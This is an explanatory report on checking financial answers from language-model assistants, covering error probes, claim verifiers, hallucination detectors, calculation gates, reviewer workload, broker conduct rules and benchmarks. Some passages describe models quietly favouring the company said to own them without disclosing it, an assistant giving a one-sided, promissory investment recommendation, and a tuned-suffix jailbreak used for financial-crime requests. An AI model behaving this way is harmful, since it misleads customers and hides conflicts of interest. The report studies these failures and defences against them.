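- A linear probe is a simple statistical classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it writes. Wang trained it on answers that were already marked right or wrong. It reads a layer two thirds of the way through the network and averages over the whole answer.

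The comparison uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. These are the results for confident answers on FinQA.

| Signal | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single output signal | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
| All output signals combined | 0.646 | 0.540 | 0.646 |
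| Probe that reads the model before it answers | 0.727 | 0.699 | 0.715 |
| Probe that reads the model as it answers | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |

The probe adds 0.13 to 0.15 to the best output signal. It helps most when the model finds the right figures but applies the wrong operation, and when it gets the sign wrong. Output signals detect both kinds of error little better than chance. The probe helps less when the model picks the wrong figure, and it has no consistent advantage on errors of scale.

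The probe's scores are less impressive than they look. In a smaller trial, a probe on a network with random internal numbers reached 0.625, because the text alone contains clues. Much of the signal is also present before the model writes anything, which suggests the probe is partly detecting difficult questions rather than faulty answers.

A firm would use such a score to decide which answers a person should check. Reviewers who check 20% of Qwen's answers see 45% of its errors when the probe selects the answers, 37% with self-assessment and 20% with random selection. For Llama, the probe did no better than the combined output signals, at 38%. Qwen gets about 300 of every 1,000 FinQA questions wrong, so reviewers who check the 200 answers selected by the probe would see about 135 errors. About 165 errors would remain among the 800 unchecked answers, an error rate of about 21%.

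The probe needs access to a model's internals, so firms can use it on models they run themselves but not on those they reach through a supplier's interface, which is the usual arrangement in the Cambridge survey. A probe trained on FinQA worked poorly on TAT-QA, and vice versa, so each new task needs its own labelled examples. Wang tested only models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, without their extended reasoning modes, on questions with numerical answers. The error rates in the first table are therefore a poor guide to today's leading models, though those models may show the same pattern of repeated, consistent mistakes.

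### Checking an answer claim by claim

A reviewer cannot tell from a single score for a whole answer which part to doubt. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that checks each statement separately. For example, if a model writes, "Revenue was $6,200 million, and the free cash flow margin was 15.8%," the system checks the revenue figure and the margin separately.

1. Retrieval. The software finds the relevant passages and tables in the filing, keeping each figure with its row and column headings.
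2. Splitting. It divides the answer into single claims and sorts them into six types: numerical, temporal, entity (such as who holds which post), comparative, regulatory and computational. Here revenue is a numerical claim and the margin a computational one.
3. Matching. It pairs each claim with the evidence for it.
4. Verdict. A small model labels each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. For computational claims, the software picks one of 47 formula templates, fetches the inputs from the tables and recalculates, with a tolerance of 0.5%. It gets 15.0%, so the margin of 15.8% is contradicted.
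5. Rewriting. It replaces the faulty claim and cites the table, row and column. A firm can also choose to have it remove the claim without a replacement.

To test FinGround's detector, three financial experts labelled the claims in 1,200 answers written by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Of the claims FinGround flagged, 92.7% were unsupported (precision), and it found 90.2% of the unsupported claims (recall). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 91.4, compared with 79.1 for the best rival system. GPT-4o scored 95.0 as a checker but cost $0.047 per question, almost 16 times as much as the small model.

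Recall fell to 71.4% when the wrong value was within 5% of the true one. The invented company's margin of 14.5%, which came from rounding too early, is in this range. Guo and colleagues conclude that people must check every numerical claim wherever small errors matter.

FinGround reduced hallucinated claims by 68% compared with the strongest baseline using the same retrieved passages. On FinQA, the rate of unsupported claims was 11.3% for GPT-4o reasoning step by step and 3.6% for FinGround, but the share of correct final answers did not improve (75.8% for GPT-4o and 75.1% for FinGround). Even when the filing supports every claim in an answer, the answer can use the wrong period or definition for the question.

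Guo and colleagues also found that the correction introduced a new mistake in 4.1% of the rewritten claims they examined. In one case, the system changed a stated improvement in operating margin of 3.2 percentage points to 1.2, when the true figure was 1.1. An automatic correction therefore needs the same scrutiny as the original answer.

### Which errors detectors miss

A detector's score depends on which errors the test contains. Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025) built *PHANTOM*, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations in long financial documents, because existing tests did not cover the length and numerical precision of financial filings. For each question about a short passage from a US filing, a model wrote one faithful answer and one hallucinated answer. The researchers then surrounded the passage with more filing text, up to 30,000 tokens, so that the evidence appeared at the beginning,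 middle or end. They found that models without extra training had severe difficulty detecting hallucinations in long documents, and that fine-tuning open models on the dataset was a promising way to improve detection.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, examined 15,443 pairs of answers from PHANTOM and found that the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. A detector could therefore do well by labelling long answers as hallucinated without checking them against the filing, and some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from this.

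To find out which errors a detector misses, Chen and colleagues had a model write 454 hallucinated answers in each of nine categories. A second pass confirmed that 3,654 of the 4,086 answers, or 89%, were hallucinations. They asked a detector based on a language model to judge all of them. The table gives its results for seven of the categories.

| Kind of error | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|
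| Invented or misstated regulation | 5.3% |
| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Wrong company, person or other entity | 17.6% |
| Conclusion that the source does not support | 26.4% |
| Error in reasoning | 38.2% |
| PHANTOM's own style of hallucination | 46.8% |

The detector was much better at checking facts than at checking reasoning. A firm that relied on its low miss rate for numbers could still overlook a sentence that draws the wrong conclusion from correct numbers. Document length made no difference in this experiment.

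The detector missed more hallucinations when the wording had moved further from the correct answer. This need not contradict FinGround's trouble with near misses, because the two studies measure different distances. Changing $930 million to either $920 million or $93 million alters one word, but the first change barely affects the value and the second reduces it by 90%.

Chen and colleagues improved the detector by having it first decide whether an answer was hallucinated and then name the type. Its accuracy rose from 80.2% to 95.6% on the first decision and from 44.7% to 56.1% on naming the type. The figures for the first decision mean little on their own because 89% of the answers were hallucinations. A detector that labelled every answer a hallucination would have scored 89%, better than the original detector. The improved version is also given the correct answer, which would not be available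 in real use, and Chen and colleagues tested it on the same examples they had used to design it.

### Stopping a question before the calculation

VerifiQuant decides whether a question justifies a numerical answer before it calculates one, whereas a detector examines an existing answer. For each financial formula, it stores a "contract", a file that contains the code for the calculation and states when the formula applies, which inputs it needs, the limits on those inputs and which conventions could change the result. If there is a contract for the free cash flow margin, for example, a question about that margin passes through six gates.

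1. Scope. A keyword search picks up to four contracts that best match the question, and a language model selects one or reports that none fits. A question about whether to buy the company's shares would stop here.
2. Intent. If the user names only a broad goal that several contracts could serve, such as "How healthy are its finances?", the system asks which quantity the user wants. The same selection step handles scope and intent.
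3. Inputs. The model copies values from the text into the contract's fields, and ordinary code checks that no required field is empty. If the text does not give capital expenditure, the system asks for it.
4. Boundaries. Code compares the values with the contract's limits. The contract for loans expects the interest rate as a decimal, so an entry of 6 in place of 0.06 stops the question.
5. Ambiguity. The model judges whether the question leaves open a convention that the contract lists. If the choice changes the calculation, as deducting lease payments would, the system presents the options and waits. If it changes only how to read the result, the system continues with a warning.
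6. Computation. The contract's code calculates (1,240 − 310) / 6,200 and returns 15.0%.

The language model never does the arithmetic, and the system stores a report of each decision, but the model still chooses the contract and copies the values. If it takes revenue from the previous year's column, 5,900 is a reasonable value, so it passes every gate and the answer is 15.8%. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not verify where a value came from.

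They tested the gates on 80 "traps", questions altered so that no single number was a valid answer. One baseline received the same contracts from the search and wrote its own program for the calculation. Another did the same, but its prompt also described all the checks. All three systems used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the false numeric acceptance rate for each kind of trap, with 20 traps per kind.

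| Defect in the question | Program only | Program with checks as text | VerifiQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Value outside the limits | 90% | 30% | 8.3% |
| Open convention | 95% | 80% | 21.7% |
| Outside the scope | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| All traps | 48.8% | 27.5% | 10.4% |

Nearly all of VerifiQuant's advantage comes from two kinds of trap. In one, Ko and colleagues changed a share's previous price to $2.50. Both baselines reported a one-week gain of 6,500%, while VerifiQuant stopped because its contract caps changes at 200%. Telling a model to watch for missing inputs worked as well as a gate, since a missing input is easy to see. VerifiQuant's only failures on missing inputs came from two faulty traps, where the contract had a legitimate default value. The traps contain equal numbers of each defect, but a firm whose users mainly forget to supply inputs would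 see little benefit.

VerifiQuant's safety seems to depend more on asking about scope, inputs, limits and conventions separately, with specific rules for each formula, than on running those rules as code. In a further experiment, Ko and colleagues gave the model the contract's checks as text, one stage at a time, and let the model judge all of them. The false numeric acceptance rate was 8.8%, as good as VerifiQuant's. Code helped with coverage, because programs written by the model often failed to run.

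On 250 well-posed questions, the gates did not help. VerifiQuant answered 81.2% correctly, compared with 96.8% for the program-only baseline and 92.0% for the baseline with checks as text. Its silent-wrong rate was 2.8%, against 2.4% and 0.9% respectively. The gates did better than a simple rule of answering only when five attempts agreed. Ko and colleagues found that this rule gave the same 84.0% coverage as VerifiQuant, but a selective accuracy of 92.4% instead of 96.7%. Consistent mistakes therefore also occur in a stronger model than the ones Wang studied.

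These results come from favourable conditions, because Ko and colleagues generated the library of 250 contracts automatically from the formulas and questions in the test, so every well-posed question had a matching contract. When they rebuilt the library from 50 formulas and asked 199 questions that the library did not cover, VerifiQuant declined 88.9% of them and answered 7.0% correctly. The program-only baseline answered 95.0% correctly using knowledge from the model's training. VerifiQuant's silent-wrong rate was 4.0%, compared with 4.5% for the baseline, so declining most of the questions barely reduced silent errors.

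A further test used 80 questions that GPT-5.2 had drafted without access to the contracts. Five people with training in finance decided, without seeing any system's output, whether the response to each question should be an answer, a request for information, a clarification or a refusal. They agreed closely and judged that 46 questions should not get a plain number. VerifiQuant answered 4 of these 46 with a plain number, the baseline with checks as text answered 6, and the program-only baseline answered 26. The difference between 4 and 6 could easily be chance. VerifiQuant also answered only 7 of the 34 questions that should get a number, mostly because its library had no suitable contract.

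### The load on reviewers

The following table applies these percentages to 1,000 well-posed questions a day, all covered by the library, to show the resulting workload for a firm's staff.

| System | Numbers given | Wrong numbers among them | Questions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 992 | 24 | 8 |
| Program with checks as text | 929 | 9 | 71 |
| VerifiQuant | 840 | 28 | 160 |

Out of 1,000 answerable questions a day, VerifiQuant would pass 160 to people. If each takes ten minutes, that is almost 27 hours of work, or more than three full-time employees. VerifiQuant would answer the other 840, but 28 of those answers, or one in 30, would be wrong and unflagged. If the library did not cover the questions, staff would receive 889 of the 1,000 instead of 160.

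Which system gives fewer wrong or unjustified numbers depends on how many badly posed questions staff ask. With 50 a day on top of the 1,000 well-posed ones, VerifiQuant would give about 33 such numbers and the baseline with checks as text about 23. With 200, the totals would be about 49 and 64. The totals are equal at roughly 110 badly posed questions a day, about one in ten of all questions, so a firm needs to know how often its staff ask them before it chooses a system. This threshold is approximate because VerifiQuant's figure for well-posed questions is based on 7 wrong numbers in a single run of 250.

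Some of the stopped questions can be answered once the person who asked clarifies them. To estimate the most that clarification could achieve, Ko and colleagues had a program that knew the intended formula rephrase the stopped questions. After two rounds, coverage rose from 84.0% to 96.8% and accuracy from 81.2% to 93.6%, while the silent-wrong rate stayed close to 3%. By that estimate, the system could return a number for at most 128 of the 160 stopped questions without a specialist's help. Real users would probably do worse, since they do not always know which definition they want.

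### Review before use and monitoring during use

A person can check every answer before anyone relies on it, or monitor the system during use. With monitoring, answers go straight to the user while a person watches samples, alerts and trends and can stop the system. The OCC's framework for examiners puts both kinds of checking into one component.

Reviewing every answer before use takes a lot of staff time. At five minutes per answer, checking all 840 of VerifiQuant's numbers takes 70 hours a day, the work of almost nine people. Precise citations can make checking much faster. In the four-week trial of FinGround, 24 analysts at one financial firm asked 1,847 questions about 43 filings. They reported that they could verify a claim in seconds when the citation pointed to a particular table cell, compared with minutes when it pointed to a paragraph. If each check took 30 seconds, the same 840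 checks would take seven hours. The analysts most valued explanations of specific conflicts between the answer and the source, such as a note that the source gives $4.2 billion and the answer $4.8 billion.

The benefit also depends on how many errors the reviewers notice. If they catch 90% of the 28 wrong numbers each day, about three get through, and if they catch 50%, 14 do. A reviewer who finds an error in only one of every 30 answers may well start to skim. Guo and colleagues worry about this tendency, known as automation bias, for people to check less of a system's work when they trust it.

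Their trial does not establish how large r is. The analysts overrode between 5.8% and 6.3% of the system's flags each week, with no trend, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that the analysts did not tire of alerts. The analysts also reported 27 hallucinations that the system had missed, more than half of them in calculated figures. Guo and colleagues give a miss rate of 3.8%, but 27 is only 1.5% of the 1,847 questions, so the rate must have a different base, which they do not state. More importantly, the figures leave out any error that both the system and the analysts missed. Guo and colleagues call the trial uncontrolled and its results qualitative.

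The other studies leave the same gap. Wang counts an error as caught as soon as the answer reaches a reviewer, which assumes that r is 100%. Ko and colleagues tested replies to clarifying questions with a scripted user and leave a study with real users for future work. None of these researchers gave reviewers answers with known errors and counted how many they found. This omission is serious because most British firms in the Bank of England survey use agents to support decisions by people, and so rely on those people to notice mistakes.

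Monitoring during use costs less but finds errors more slowly. Without reference answers, a firm can estimate its silent-wrong rate only by checking a sample. If a supervisor checks 30 of VerifiQuant's 840 numbers at random on a day when 28 are wrong, there is about a 36% chance that none of the 30 is wrong. Over five such days, the chance of seeing no error falls below 1%. Random sampling is therefore good for estimating an error rate over time but poor at stopping a particular wrong figure. Checking the answers that a suspicion score like Wang's flags finds more errors for the same effort, but it cannot replace random sampling, because the error rate among suspicious answers is higher than the overall rate.

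Trends in overrides are another signal that is easy to collect, and Guo and colleagues plan to track them in the production version of FinGround. However, a fall in the override rate could mean either that the system has improved or that the analysts have stopped checking. To tell which, a firm can slip answers with known errors into the reviewers' queue and count how many they correct. If it plants 50 such answers over a month and the reviewers correct 35, r is about 70%, and roughly eight of the 28 wrong numbers a day would still get past them.

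## How a plausible answer can break the rules

Detectors, gates and reviewers mostly look for answers that contradict their sources. An answer can match its sources on every figure and still be one the firm is not allowed to give. Suppose a customer of an American broker asks its assistant, "Should I move my savings into this fund?" She has $18,000 in an account that pays 3%, and she wants to use it as the deposit on a home next year. The assistant says yes, explaining that the fund has returned 9% a year over the past five years and charges only 0.4%, so she will earn three times as much.

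The 9%, 0.4% and 3% figures are all correct, but the assistant left out that the fund lost 22% in one of those five years and that a sister company of the broker manages it. If the fund loses 22% again, she will have $14,040 when she needs the deposit.

### Six breaches

The reply commits the first four breaches in this table. The other two could easily follow in the same conversation.

| Breach | Example | Main US rule | Main UK rule |
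|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation without a proper basis | "Yes", to someone who needs the money in a year | Regulation Best Interest | Suitability rules and permission to advise |
| One-sided account of risk | The average return without the 22% loss | FINRA Rule 2210 | Communications must be fair, clear and not misleading |
| Missing disclosure | No mention of the sister company | Regulation Best Interest | Rules on conflicts of interest |
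| Promise of returns | "You will earn three times as much" | FINRA Rule 2210 | Communications must be fair, clear and not misleading |
| Outdated rule or allowance | Last year's limit on tax-free saving | FINRA Rule 2210 | Consumer Duty |
| Leak of confidential data | What another client holds in the same fund | Regulation S-P | Data protection law |

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Regulation Best Interest has applied since June 2020. It requires a broker that recommends a security to a retail customer to act in that customer's best interest and not put its own interest first. The broker needs a reasonable basis for believing that the product suits the customer's age, finances, tax position, time horizon, need for cash and tolerance for risk. A year is a short horizon for a fund that can lose a fifth of its value, but the same "yes" might be defensible for someone with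 twenty years to wait and other savings. Whether an answer complies therefore depends on which customer receives it.

The SEC has no fixed definition of a recommendation, but it considers whether the customer could reasonably take the message as a call to act. A message tailored to one person is more likely to count. Telling a customer that the fund charges 0.4% is not a recommendation, but telling her to move her savings is. The broker must also disclose material facts about the recommendation, including its own conflicts of interest, before or when making it. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* that SEC examiners plan new reviews of brokers under the regulation.

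### The British line between guidance and advice

In Britain, the firm would first have to ask whether it was allowed to answer the question. Guidance gives general information, such as how share funds differ from savings accounts. For a firm authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority, regulated advice means a personal recommendation, in which the firm presents a particular investment as suitable for the customer or bases the recommendation on her circumstances. "Yes, because it pays more than your savings account" very probably counts as regulated advice. A firm needs specific permission to give such advice, and a business that carries on regulated activities without authorisation commits a criminal offence.

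Since April 2026 there has been a category between the two, called targeted support. A firm with permission may suggest an option it has designed for a group of customers with shared characteristics, such as people who hold a lot of cash, have no expensive debts and don't need the money for years. An assistant could handle the question this way, but it would have to find out whether the customer belongs to the group. The customer in our example does not, because she needs the money to buy a home.

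The Consumer Duty applies to both guidance and advice. It requires firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and support retail customers in pursuing their financial objectives. Firms must also communicate in a way that customers are likely to understand and can use to make informed decisions. A reply can therefore stay within guidance and still fall short of the Duty, for example by explaining the fund's charges correctly in language the customer cannot follow.

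### Promises of returns

FINRA's Rule 2210 requires everything brokers write to the public to be fair and balanced, and it forbids statements that are false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading. "You will earn three times as much" is promissory, even if it later turns out to be true.

The rule also restricts forecasts that a broker words more carefully. In February 2026 the SEC (2026) published a filing in which FINRA described the position at the time: a ban on projections of performance and targeted returns, with set exceptions. There were three. They covered invented examples that explain how the mathematics works, some tools for analysing investments, and the target prices that analysts publish in their research. In October 2026 the SEC approved a fourth, as Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, describes. It will let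 brokers present projected performance or targeted returns on three conditions:

- the firm has written procedures to ensure that the communication is relevant to the likely finances and objectives of its audience;
- the audience receives enough information to understand the assumptions, risks and limitations;
- the firm keeps records that show where each projection came from.

FINRA expects firms to send projections only to investors with the resources and expertise to evaluate them, which generally rules out mass or general retail audiences. The same forecast could therefore be lawful in a presentation to a pension fund and unlawful in a chat assistant open to every customer. The firm would also have to know where the model got the number. For forecasts from outside fund managers, FINRA expects brokers to evaluate the source and check whether the available information supports the projection,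 though not to verify every assumption, but a projection that the model composed from its training data has no source to evaluate.

### Who approves the text

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) restates that brokers are responsible for their communications whether a person or AI wrote them. Rule 2210 also governs who must check the text, but the current rule suits generated answers poorly. A written message to no more than 25 retail customers within 30 days is correspondence, which a firm may supervise flexibly. A message to more than 25 is a retail communication, which a principal (a qualified supervisor) must approve before first use, unless it neither recommends anything nor promotes the firm's products.

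An assistant's reply to one customer looks like correspondence. If 26 customers ask about the same fund in a month and get much the same reply, it starts to look like a retail communication that nobody approved. Because the model words each reply a little differently, the firm may struggle to tell which category applies. FINRA acknowledges that the requirement is hard to apply to AI-generated text, and that speed and volume make it harder.

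Notice 26-14, published on 9 July 2026, proposes to replace the fixed requirement with risk-based review. Each firm would write procedures that determine which kinds of retail communication need a principal's approval in advance. For the rest, it would have to train its staff, monitor what goes out, and keep evidence that it followed its procedures. FINRA lists eight factors for firms to consider, including the complexity of the product, how the firm distributes the message and the firm's history of problems. The reply about the fund would raise concerns under four others, because it makes a recommendation, promotes an affiliate's product, addresses an individual and cites performance. A reply explaining how to reset a password would raise none of these concerns.

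The notice also contains unusually good data on how often human-written material breaks the rules. Firms must file some kinds of retail communication with FINRA, whose staff review each filing. These are the results for 2023 to 2025.

| Filings | Number | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| Filed before first use, in total | 4,501 | 24% |
| Filed before first use, by firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
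| Filed before first use, with funds' own rankings or comparisons | 1,315 | 13% |

A principal has to approve a communication before the firm files it, so roughly 18,000 items broke the rules even though a qualified person had approved them. New firms account for about four fifths of the non-compliant items in the second row, which suggests that experience matters a great deal. The figures do not separate serious breaches from small ones or AI-written text from the rest, and they cover only the types of material that firms must file or choose to file. They are still the closest thing to a human baseline for an assistant that writes to customers.

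The data can support either side of the argument about the proposal. If sign-off misses one item in ten, firms might do better to concentrate their reviewers on the riskiest messages. But the proposal relies on each firm to judge which messages are risky, and new firms have a poor record of judging their own text. FINRA partly allows for this by proposing that new firms' year of mandatory advance filing start with their first filing. The year now starts when membership takes effect, and many firms wait months before filing anything.

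FINRA would also let firms publish funds' own rankings and comparisons before filing them, as long as they file within ten business days. It concedes that investors might act on misleading material before anyone corrects it. In 2025, its reviews of filings made after first use took 15 business days on average, so a misleading comparison could circulate for about five weeks.

Comments closed on 11 September 2026. *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, written by a supervisor of advertising at a firm, supports the change because the volume of digital and technology-assisted content is growing. *Matt Collins Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* also generally supports it. *FINRA Seeks to Modernize Rule 2210* (Connors, Leon and colleagues, 2026) describes a drawback for brokers. A firm can now meet the requirement by obtaining a signature, but under the proposal its compliance would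 depend on whether its whole system of supervision was reasonable. It also notes that retail research reports would still need a principal's approval. The SEC has to review any final version, and the present approval requirement stands until a new rule takes effect.

### Why general models write such answers

In the last stage of training, developers reward the answers that raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer direct, complete replies. "Yes", with three supporting figures, looks more helpful than "That depends on when you need the money". The ratings do not depend on whether a particular broker is allowed to give that answer to a particular person, so this training does little to teach the model which answers are allowed.

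The model often lacks the facts as well. The customer did not mention the home in her question. Her plans may be in the notes of an adviser at another branch, and the broker's link to the fund manager may be in a legal database that the assistant cannot search. Unless the harness supplies the firm's permissions, its conflicts of interest and the customer's circumstances, the model fills the gaps with typical assumptions.

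Rules also differ by country and change over time. In Britain a saver can put up to £20,000 a year into tax-free Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs), all of it in cash if they choose. From 6 April 2027, most people under 65 will be able to put only £12,000 of that in cash. A model that learned the older rule will then give them the wrong answer.

The British consumer organisation Which? tested a related weakness in 2025, when it put 40 questions about money and other consumer matters to six AI tools. One question asked how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, which is £5,000 above the actual limit. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the mistake and gave suggestions that could have led a saver to break the limit. The developers have since replaced the models, and one question cannot establish an error rate, but the test shows that a model can accept a false premise and still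 produce a helpful-sounding answer. The conduct rules for brokers and banks mostly do not cover the makers of these general tools, but a bank would be responsible if its own assistant gave the same reply.

### FinTrust: disclosure, privacy and bias

Models sometimes break rules even when they have the relevant information. *FINTRUST* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave models the relevant fact and checked whether they disclosed it. The full benchmark tested eleven models on 15,680 questions across seven areas. Four of the models were from OpenAI and Google, four were open general models, and three were open models trained for finance. All date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date as a ranking.

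The part on conflicts of interest has 2,560 items. Hu and colleagues paired a company whose share price later rose (A) with one whose share price later fell (B). The model received past prices and social media posts about both companies and had to pick the better investment. The instructions also said that either A or B owned the model, and half of the versions explicitly required transparency. An unbiased model would choose A equally often whichever company owned it.

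Most models chose B more often when B was the owner, and they rarely mentioned the ownership in their reasoning. The disclosure rate was 6.1% for GPT-4.1, 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.5% for Fin-R1, a finance model. The highest rate was 14.1%, for a small version of DianJin-R1, another finance model. When told to be transparent, the models chose A even less often. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models treated ownership as sensitive information to be kept private, whereas the law requires a broker to disclose it.

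The models had to choose between two companies, not write to a customer. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, searched their reasoning for a mention of the owner. An assistant that writes a full reply might disclose more, so the percentages are weak evidence about customer service. The shift towards the owner's company is more worrying because it affected the recommendation itself. In the example, the assistant's "yes" would come partly from the broker's interest in the fund.

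Bias can also arise without anyone intending it. Hu and colleagues gave the models the names of companies in the Russell 3000, an index of US shares, and had them choose "buy" or "sell" with no other information. They measured differences between industries with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values, where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.8 as large. The average was 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.27 for GPT-4.1, but 1.17 for o4-mini and 1.18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of the gap between models may come from the method, which used word probabilities where models reveal them and counted "buy" answers for the others, including many reasoning models. A customer who asks about a technology fund could nevertheless get a different reply from one who asks about a utilities fund, for no reason connected with either fund.

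To test privacy, Hu and colleagues invented personal records with Social Security, bank account and credit card numbers, then asked 3,000 questions that the models should always have refused to answer. OpenAI's o4-mini refused most often, while the three finance models almost never refused, which Hu and colleagues attribute to abilities lost in fine-tuning. Li and Liu's *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* gives another reason for caution about finance-trained models, because the fine-tuned models in that study invented figures. Hinting at privacy in the instructions worked better than stating it outright.

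The design cannot measure the opposite mistake, which is refusing a legitimate request. A customer who has logged in and asks for her own account number is entitled to it, but a model that refused everyone would get a perfect score. The firm needs to check who is asking, and the software around the model can do that more reliably than the model.

### When compliance is the question

Compliance staff and auditors also ask models whether a document follows the rules. Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues (2025) studied this with the auditing firm PwC Germany in *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models*. Accounting standards contain long lists of requirements, such as stating the amount of receivables (money that customers owe) due in more than a year. For each requirement, an auditor has to find the relevant passages in a company's report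 and decide whether they satisfy it.

The system from Berger and colleagues finds the five passages most relevant to each requirement, and a language model then judges whether those passages comply. The researchers tested it against verdicts labelled by PwC auditors, using 100 requirements from ten reports under the international standards, IFRS, and 120 labels from three reports under German law, the HGB. They tried six models with eight prompts each. The models are old (GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5 and three of Llama 2) because the work was first published in 2023, though it was posted again in July 2025.

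GPT-4 did best overall, with an average F1 score across the prompts of 71.7% on IFRS and 59.3% on the German rules. However, the correct verdict was "no" in 82 of the 100 IFRS cases, so a program that always answered "no" would score about 74% under the paper's method, which weights each class by its size. GPT-4's score with its best prompt was only slightly higher, at 77.1%.

The same problem affects the result that Berger and colleagues emphasise. PwC mainly wanted to avoid passing a text that breaks a requirement, so they looked for the model that was best at finding a "no". They chose Llama-2-70b, which found 96% of those cases, and 80% of its "no" verdicts were right. These figures imply that it answered "no" about 96 times in a sample of 100, so an auditor who used it would have to recheck nearly every item. Its F1 score on "no" was 87.5, lower than the score of about 90 that a program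 would get by always answering "no".

The search probably also contributed to the many "no" labels. The reports came from companies whose accounts complied with the standards, so "no" presumably often meant that the five retrieved passages did not show compliance, although another page might have. A system that checks rules against retrieved text needs to be able to answer "unclear" to distinguish missing evidence from a breach of the rules. The auditors used "unclear" for 23 of the 120 German labels, but no model managed to identify that class.

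The wording of the prompt affected results more than it should in a compliance tool. As printed in the paper, two of the prompts contain the same example about receivables, but one gives the verdict as "yes" and the other as "no". On IFRS, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 70.0% with the "yes" version and 35.2% with the "no" version. GPT-4 fell only from 70.1% to 67.7%, so better models may be less sensitive to a misleading example. Berger and colleagues concluded that they were not confident in unmodified models for this work. Today's models read far better, and this study doesn't show how they would do, but the comparison with a program that always answers "no" is worth repeating in any newer test.

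### Defences and their limits

A firm can use a classifier, or the model itself, to divert questions that ask for a recommendation. "Should I move my savings into this fund?" is easy to recognise, but "Is this fund better than my savings account?" is harder because a comparison can amount to a recommendation without containing the word "should". In Ko and colleagues' experiment with formula contracts, even the simplest system stopped every question outside the scope, but the scope was defined by subject matter. No comparable test covers the distinction between guidance and advice.

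Writing the limit into the model's instructions is the simplest way to impose it and probably the weakest, because the instruction to be transparent made matters worse in FinTrust. Users can also try to get around the limit. Hu and colleagues attacked the models with requests for help with ten financial crimes, from tax evasion to insider trading. One method adds text that an algorithm has tuned to make the model begin its reply with a word such as "Sure". It worked on most of the models, and only o4-mini withstood it.

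Software can also check the finished reply. A list of phrases such as "guaranteed" and "you will earn" can catch promises of returns, but it cannot catch omissions, such as the missing 22% loss and the undisclosed conflict in the example. A second language model can instead check the reply against one rule at a time, for example whether it mentions a loss wherever it mentions a gain. FINRA accepts such checks as part of a firm's supervision if the firm vets, tests and monitors the model. The accounting study is the closest test of this rule-by-rule checking, and it shows that a firm should measure false alarms as carefully as missed breaches.

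Required disclosures are the most dependable defence because ordinary code can insert them. If the fund is on the list of the sister company's products, the software adds a sentence about the relationship, whatever the model wrote. FinTrust gives a good reason not to leave this to the model. The method works only for facts the firm can list in advance, and a standard warning does not balance a one-sided answer. A customer learns much less from "Capital at risk" below three sentences of praise than from the $14,040.

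The last defence is to refer the customer to a person licensed to advise, who can ask for information the model lacked, such as the planned home purchase, and take responsibility for the recommendation. Qualified people also make mistakes, as FINRA's data on approved communications show.

Referral takes up too much adviser time if the system uses it too freely. Suppose 100 of 1,000 daily questions need an adviser, who spends twenty minutes on each, for a total of about 33 hours. If a cautious classifier also refers 15% of the other 900, it adds 135 conversations and 45 hours, more than the necessary referrals take. The system could instead refuse without offering a person, but fewer than one in ten British adults take regulated financial advice in a year, so customers told to consult a financial adviser often get no further help. A firm that leaves customers without usable information may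 itself be in breach of the Consumer Duty.

Caution need not make a model less useful. Another part of FinTrust scored answers from 1 to 6 on questions that the documents could answer and on questions that they could not, where the model should decline. Every model scored lower on the unanswerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash was close to the best on answerable questions, with 5.86, and second best on unanswerable ones, with 4.28. GPT-4.1 scored 5.87 on answerable questions but only 3.86 on unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions involve missing or irrelevant documents, however, so a model that does well on them may still fail to recognize when it is giving advice.

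A reply within the rules can still help the customer with $18,000. The assistant can tell her that the fund averaged 9% a year but lost 22% in one year, and that such a loss would leave her with $14,040. It can also state the 0.4% charge and the sister company's role, explain that people usually keep money they need within a year in cash, and offer an appointment with an adviser who can discuss her own case. Retrieval and a calculator supply the figures, and a list supplies the sentence about the sister company. The model only has to put this information into plain words without answering "yes".

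## Whether the explanation shows how the answer was reached

The compliant reply to the customer with $18,000 contains a return, a loss and a charge. Somebody may ask the broker where these figures came from, and what counts as a good explanation depends on who asks.

A customer refused a loan needs a reason she can understand and act on, including which facts counted against her and what would have changed the decision. The firm's reviewer needs to check an answer faster than by redoing the work, so the exact places in the filing and the definition matter most. Examiners at a supervisor such as the OCC seldom care about a single answer. They want evidence that the firm knows what drives the system, including in situations that have not come up yet, and that the reasons it gives customers are true. An explanation such as "(1,240 − 310) / 6,200, from the cash flow and income statements" is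 nearly ideal for the reviewer, but most customers would find it obscure, and an examiner would learn about only one question from it.

Systems offer four main kinds of explanation: a citation to a passage, a formula or program that anyone can run, the model's written reasoning, and a measurement of which parts of the input affected the answer.

### Citations

A model can write citations along with its answer, or a second step can search for passages that match the finished answer. Either way, a citation proves only that the cited place exists and, if software has checked a quotation, that the quoted words appear there.

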